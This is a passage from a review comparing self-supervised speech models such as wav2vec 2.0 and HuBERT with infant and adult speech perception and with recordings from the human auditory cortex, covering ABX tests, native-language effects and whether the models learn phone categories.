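Restricting filters to a formula also has similar effects in vision and audio. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, networks whose early kernels had to be Gabor functions were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes more so. SincNet and LEAF do about as well as free kernels on many tasks, though LEAF's filters mostly stay near their starting frequencies.

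The largest practical difference is that image networks usually learn their first layer from pixels, whereas most speech models still take log-mel features. This probably has more to do with computation than with which filters are better. A mel filterbank saves a great deal of computation, whereas a bank of 30 Gabor filters turns the three colour values of each pixel into 30 numbers and so adds to the work of the later layers, so image networks had little to lose by learning their own first layer.

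In both vision and hearing, the match between networks and biology extends beyond the first layer. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* describes a network trained on speech that alternates sparse coding with pooling. The responses of its lower units resembled those of neurons in the auditory midbrain, and the responses of its higher units resembled those recorded from the auditory cortex, although the network was not fitted to neural data. The study presents this as the first evidence that the coding strategy known from vision also works for hearing.

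### Infants and learned sounds

Adults' native language affects how they hear foreign speech. Japanese speakers often confuse English [r] and [l], and English speakers often confuse the vowels of French "rue" and "roue". American and Japanese infants tell [r] from [l] about equally well at 6 to 8 months, but the American infants are better at it by 10 to 12 months. The traditional explanation is that infants learn the phones of their language and then fit every sound into one of them.

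Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, tested whether a learner needs phones to show this effect. They trained Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as many overlapping bell-shaped clusters, on MFCCs and their rates of change. The training data for each model was 9 to 20 hours of untranscribed speech in either American English or Japanese. For every 10 ms of a new recording, the model gives the probability that the sound belongs to each cluster. They then ran ABX tests on these probabilities.

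Of 1,295 pairs of sounds, 81.7% were easier to tell apart for the model trained on the language they came from. The models trained on Japanese were much worse than those trained on American English at telling [r] from [l]. One hour of training speech was enough for this gap to appear, and it grew with more training speech.

The clusters did not correspond to phones. There were more than ten times as many clusters as phonemes in the language, and each cluster stayed the most probable for only about a quarter of the length of a phoneme. When one speaker said the same word ten times, the middle of a given sound fell into about two different clusters, and with different speakers it fell into about three.

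This is good evidence that a native-language effect does not require phone categories. It is weaker evidence about which units a learner would find, because the model treats every 10 ms slice separately, and nothing in that setup favours units as long as a phone. A recogniser that Schatz and colleagues trained on phoneme labels showed the same effects, only larger, so the pattern in infants is compatible with learning either with or without phone categories.

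In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) argue that there is little direct evidence that infants have phone categories. They propose that infants first learn a perceptual space suited to speech, in which some sounds move apart and others closer together. If so, self-supervised models could resemble infants without having relearned the phone.

### Adult listeners and self-supervised models

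The largest comparison with adults is Millet and Dunbar's *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (2022). They used ABX results from 259 French speakers and 280 English speakers on 4,231 sets of three recordings, covering 662 pairs of phones from six languages. They trained wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and CPC on about 600 hours of French or English, and other copies on about 600 hours of sounds without human voices, such as animals and music. CPC is a smaller model that learns to pick out upcoming sounds from random alternatives.

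For each set of three recordings they computed

Δ = D(other, X) − D(target, X)

where the target contains the same phone as X and D is the distance between two recordings after stretching them in time to line up. A positive Δ means that the model would answer correctly, and a larger one that it finds the pair easier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on short extracts from running speech, with each listener group and speech model tested on its own language.

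| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 84 | 80 |
| MFCC | 76 | 77 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on speech | 88 | 88 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on other sounds | 76 | 73 |
| HuBERT, trained on speech | 87 | 87 |
| HuBERT, trained on other sounds | 77 | 78 |

Models trained on other sounds scored about the same as MFCCs, so the whole advantage of the learned vectors on this test came from training on speech. That advantage did not hold everywhere. On one set of English nonsense words, MFCCs scored 88, wav2vec 2.0 scored 84 and listeners scored 74.

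Millet and Dunbar also tested whether the models and people find the same sounds hard to tell apart, since an accurate model need not be humanlike. The speech-trained models predicted listeners' answers for individual recordings well, about as well as a recogniser trained on phoneme labels. When the results were averaged over all recordings of each pair of phones, the self-supervised models did worse than MFCCs, and the recogniser did best. Larger models trained on far more speech still did worse than MFCCs. The self-supervised models did not capture which pairs of phones are hard for people regardless of the speaker. Millet and Dunbar had picked the layer of each model that most resembled listeners, which, if anything, favoured the models.

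Last, they measured the effect of native language. For each pair of phones, they subtracted the English-trained model's average Δ from the French-trained model's, did the same with the accuracy of the two groups of listeners, and correlated the differences. CPC showed a small effect, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT showed almost none. Millet and Dunbar concluded that these last two models learn a universal space for speech sounds.

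### Phone categories as a rival predictor

A companion study shows what the models are missing. Millet, Chitoran and Dunbar (2022), in *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model*, asked French and English speakers which vowel of their own language each of 61 vowels from six languages sounded most like. If v₁ and v₂ are the shares of votes that two foreign vowels received for each native vowel, their overlap is

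overlap = Σᵢ min(v₁[i], v₂[i])

Suppose that 80% of listeners hear one vowel as the vowel of "boot" and 20% as that of "book", and that they split evenly between the two for a second vowel. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the pair should be hard to tell apart. Other participants, 81 French and 80 English speakers, took an ABX test on 79 pairs drawn from the same set of vowels.

The differences in overlap between the two languages correlated at 0.66 with the differences in accuracy between the two groups. The correlation was 0.05 for wav2vec 2.0, although Millet and colleagues had used versions fine-tuned to recognise French or English phonemes. It was also 0.05 for the type of mixture model that Schatz and colleagues had used. This limits how far the mixture model accounts for adults, but it does not refute the infant simulation, which covered overall error rates and one well-known pair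 of consonants.

The comparison favours the overlap score, which comes from human judgements and so reflects whatever influences human hearing, while the models had only the recordings. Even so, combining the score with wav2vec 2.0 predicted individual answers significantly better than either did alone, in both groups of listeners. Millet and colleagues infer that people use both native categories and finer phonetic detail when they compare sounds. On this evidence, wav2vec 2.0 resembles people in its use of finer phonetic detail but not in their use of native categories.

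### Replies and later tests

Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) object in *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* that averaging over so many pairs of phones makes a missing native-language effect hard to interpret. They compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English with one trained further on 4,200 hours of Hindi. A simple classifier was 10 points more accurate on Hindi phonemes when it used the Hindi model's vectors, and 3 points more accurate on English phonemes when it used the English model's.

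The models showed a native-language effect, but it differed from the one in human listeners. Hindi has eight consonants in the region where English has only [t] and [d]. They differ in voicing, in whether a puff of air follows (aspiration), and in whether the tongue touches the teeth or curls back. English speakers have the most trouble with tongue position and the least with aspiration. The English model distinguished consonants by tongue position and voicing about as well as the Hindi model did, but was 25 points worse on aspiration.

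The two studies do not really conflict, because Millet and Dunbar measured distances between whole vectors, which can hide differences that a classifier finds. The Hindi model also started from the English one, so Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as closer to a bilingual.

The training method may determine the direction of the effect. According to a summary in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), CPC lost some ability to tell foreign phonemes apart when trained on clean speech, but not when trained on noisy recordings of adults talking to children. *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (Yoo, 2026) isolated the objective by training the same small network, with log-mel input, in two ways on the same 11 hours of English. One version learned to fill in hidden parts of the mel spectrogram and the other learned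 to pick the true next time step from alternatives, with ten runs of each.

ABX accuracy on the raw log-mel features was 73.3% for English and 73.1% for Mandarin. It fell to 72.0% and 70.8% in the first layer of the network trained to fill in hidden parts of the input, and rose to 74.2% and 75.8% in the first layer of the network trained to predict the next step. Infants get better at native sounds and worse at some foreign ones, but neither network showed both changes. With each of the six other training objectives that Yoo tried, accuracy also changed in the same direction for both languages.

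Most of the loss on Mandarin also occurred when the networks were trained on Mandarin, so it was not due to learning English. Matching the training language to the test language made a difference of only about 2 points. The networks are tiny and were trained on little speech, so the result may not carry over to HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. wav2vec 2.0 also picks the right codebook entry from alternatives instead of filling in a spectrogram, which makes it a mixture of Yoo's two objectives. The study is more useful as a warning about random variation. An effect that was clear across ten runs was not significant in 30% of the possible sets of three, and studies of large models often train only one model per condition.

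### Recordings from the auditory cortex

The human brain may not represent speech as a list of phones. In 2014 Nima Mesgarani and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain that responds strongly to speech. *Relating dynamic brain states to dynamic machine states* reports that phonetic features described the responses of individual electrodes well. *Neural pathways for visual speech perception* likewise concludes from several studies that neurons there respond to sound patterns that signal features, such as manner of articulation, and not to single phonemes. It also describes a nearby area that responds more to highly familiar speech categories, so the brain may represent both features and categories.

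In an early comparison of the brain with speech technology, *Relating dynamic brain states to dynamic machine states* used the phonetic labels that a recogniser assigned to successive 60 ms windows of speech and found patches of the temporal cortex whose responses fitted various articulatory features. It also points out that feature and phone descriptions map onto each other, which makes it hard for such fits to rule out phones.

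*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports finer recordings, from 685 neurons at nine sites in this area. Some neurons encoded features of consonants and vowels. Others encoded pitch relative to the speaker's usual pitch, the start of a sentence, loudness over time, or how likely one sound is to follow another. Each site had a dominant type of cue, but many of its neurons encoded something else. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* used tiny electrodes in three patients and found that the activity of groups of neurons during different phonemes was arranged by the phonemes' phonetic features. This resembles the directions for voicing and nasality inside WavLM, though these studies did not compare the two directly.

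### Self-supervised models and the auditory pathway

Li and colleagues compared five speech networks with the whole pathway from the ear to the cortex. The cortical recordings came from 553 electrodes across nine English-speaking surgical patients, who listened to TIMIT sentences. The team simulated 50 neurons for the auditory nerve and 100 for the midbrain.

They gave each network the same sentences and used regression to predict the neural activity from the vectors of one layer at a time. Their score is the share of variance the network explains divided by the share a baseline explains. The baseline has 208 hand-chosen features, which include a spectrogram, phonetic features, pitch and loudness. The table gives the best layer of HuBERT for each area.

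| Area | Best Transformer layer (of 12) | Score (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve (simulated) | 1 | 1.40 |
| Midbrain (simulated) | 1 | 1.76 |
| Primary auditory cortex | 1 | 1.03 |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 10 | 1.23 |

The order of the layers broadly follows the order of the auditory pathway, and networks with other training objectives showed a similar trend. The primary auditory cortex is the exception. Most HuBERT layers did equally well there, and HuBERT's small lead over engineered features is within chance.

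The scores for the nerve and midbrain are less informative than they look because both come from a computer model. Its 50 nerve fibres have centre frequencies evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 150 to 8,000 Hz. A good match shows that HuBERT's vectors contain what a standard model of the ear computes. This is not surprising, because HuBERT's first training labels were clusters of MFCCs.

The evidence that training matters is better for the cortex. Li and colleagues measured how closely each layer's attention, which lets a Transformer draw on other time steps, followed the boundaries of earlier phonemes and syllables. Attention followed these boundaries more closely in deeper layers of the trained network, but not in a network with random weights. The layers that followed them more closely also better predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus.

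Li and colleagues also trained a HuBERT on Mandarin and recorded brain responses from three Mandarin speakers. The English model's score for English speakers was higher when they listened to English than to Mandarin, by 0.16 at the output of the convolutional layers and 0.31 at the tenth Transformer layer. The Mandarin model's score for Mandarin speakers was higher when they listened to Mandarin, and the difference grew from 0.29 to 0.41 by the ninth layer. A plain spectrogram predicted responses to both languages about equally well.

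This seems to contradict Millet and Dunbar, who found almost no native-language effect in HuBERT. But the main comparison paired each model with listeners of its own training language. A model may represent its training language better, which would raise its score for that language whoever was listening. Millet and Dunbar's test is stricter because it compares different listeners on the same recordings.

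### Phones or something finer

The comparisons with people mostly support the view that speech models resemble human listeners at a finer level than the phone. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 predict how listeners respond to particular recordings, but not which pairs of phones are generally hard to tell apart or how a listener's native language changes that. Native phoneme categories predict the effects of native language much better. If self-supervised models had converged on human phones, they should have resembled listeners most closely on these phone-level effects.

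Brain recordings fit this reading. Li and colleagues measured the share of HuBERT's activity that the phonetic features of the current sound predict but its spectrogram, pitch and loudness do not. This share rose from 1.7% at the end of the convolutional layers to 4.0% at the eleventh Transformer layer, where it exceeded the share unique to the spectrogram (2.9%). By this measure, the deep layers are more phonetic than acoustic, but a description of the current phone explains little of their activity. Much of the rest depends on context, as does activity in the superior temporal gyrus.

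Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0, a close relative of HuBERT, to transcribe speech did not improve its overall match to this part of the cortex, and it lowered the match in the deep layers. One likely reason is that training on transcription rewards a model for discarding pitch and the speaker's voice, which neurons in this area also encode. Phones are useful for spelling out words, but they seem to capture less of speech than self-supervised models and this part of the cortex both represent.

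### Shared statistics or shared design

There are two possible explanations for how much models and people agree. The first is that speech has its own structure, which any system that has to predict or compress speech will come to represent in similar ways. The second is that researchers built the models with human hearing in mind and then tested them with methods that make agreement easy to find.

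Millet and Dunbar's models trained on non-speech are the best evidence for the first explanation. They had the same architecture and objective as the speech-trained models and, in HuBERT's case, started from the same kind of MFCC labels. Only the recordings differed, but the models trained on non-speech were consistently worse than the speech-trained ones, and also worse than MFCCs, at predicting listeners' answers, so design alone does not produce the resemblance.

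The second explanation is stronger for stages closer to the ear. Schatz and colleagues' clusters, Yoo's networks and HuBERT's first labels all start from mel features, and the simulated nerve fibres in Li's study have logarithmic spacing built in. In Yoo's experiment, the trained first layer's accuracy differed by less than 3 points from that of the raw log-mel input, so most of its ability to tell phones apart came from features that engineers had modelled on hearing. The regression that predicts an electrode's response from a layer can also combine hundreds of numbers over as much as 400 ms, so it may find a good match in a layer organised quite differently from the cortex.

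The two explanations are also hard to separate if, as Lewicki suggested, speech evolved to suit the ear.
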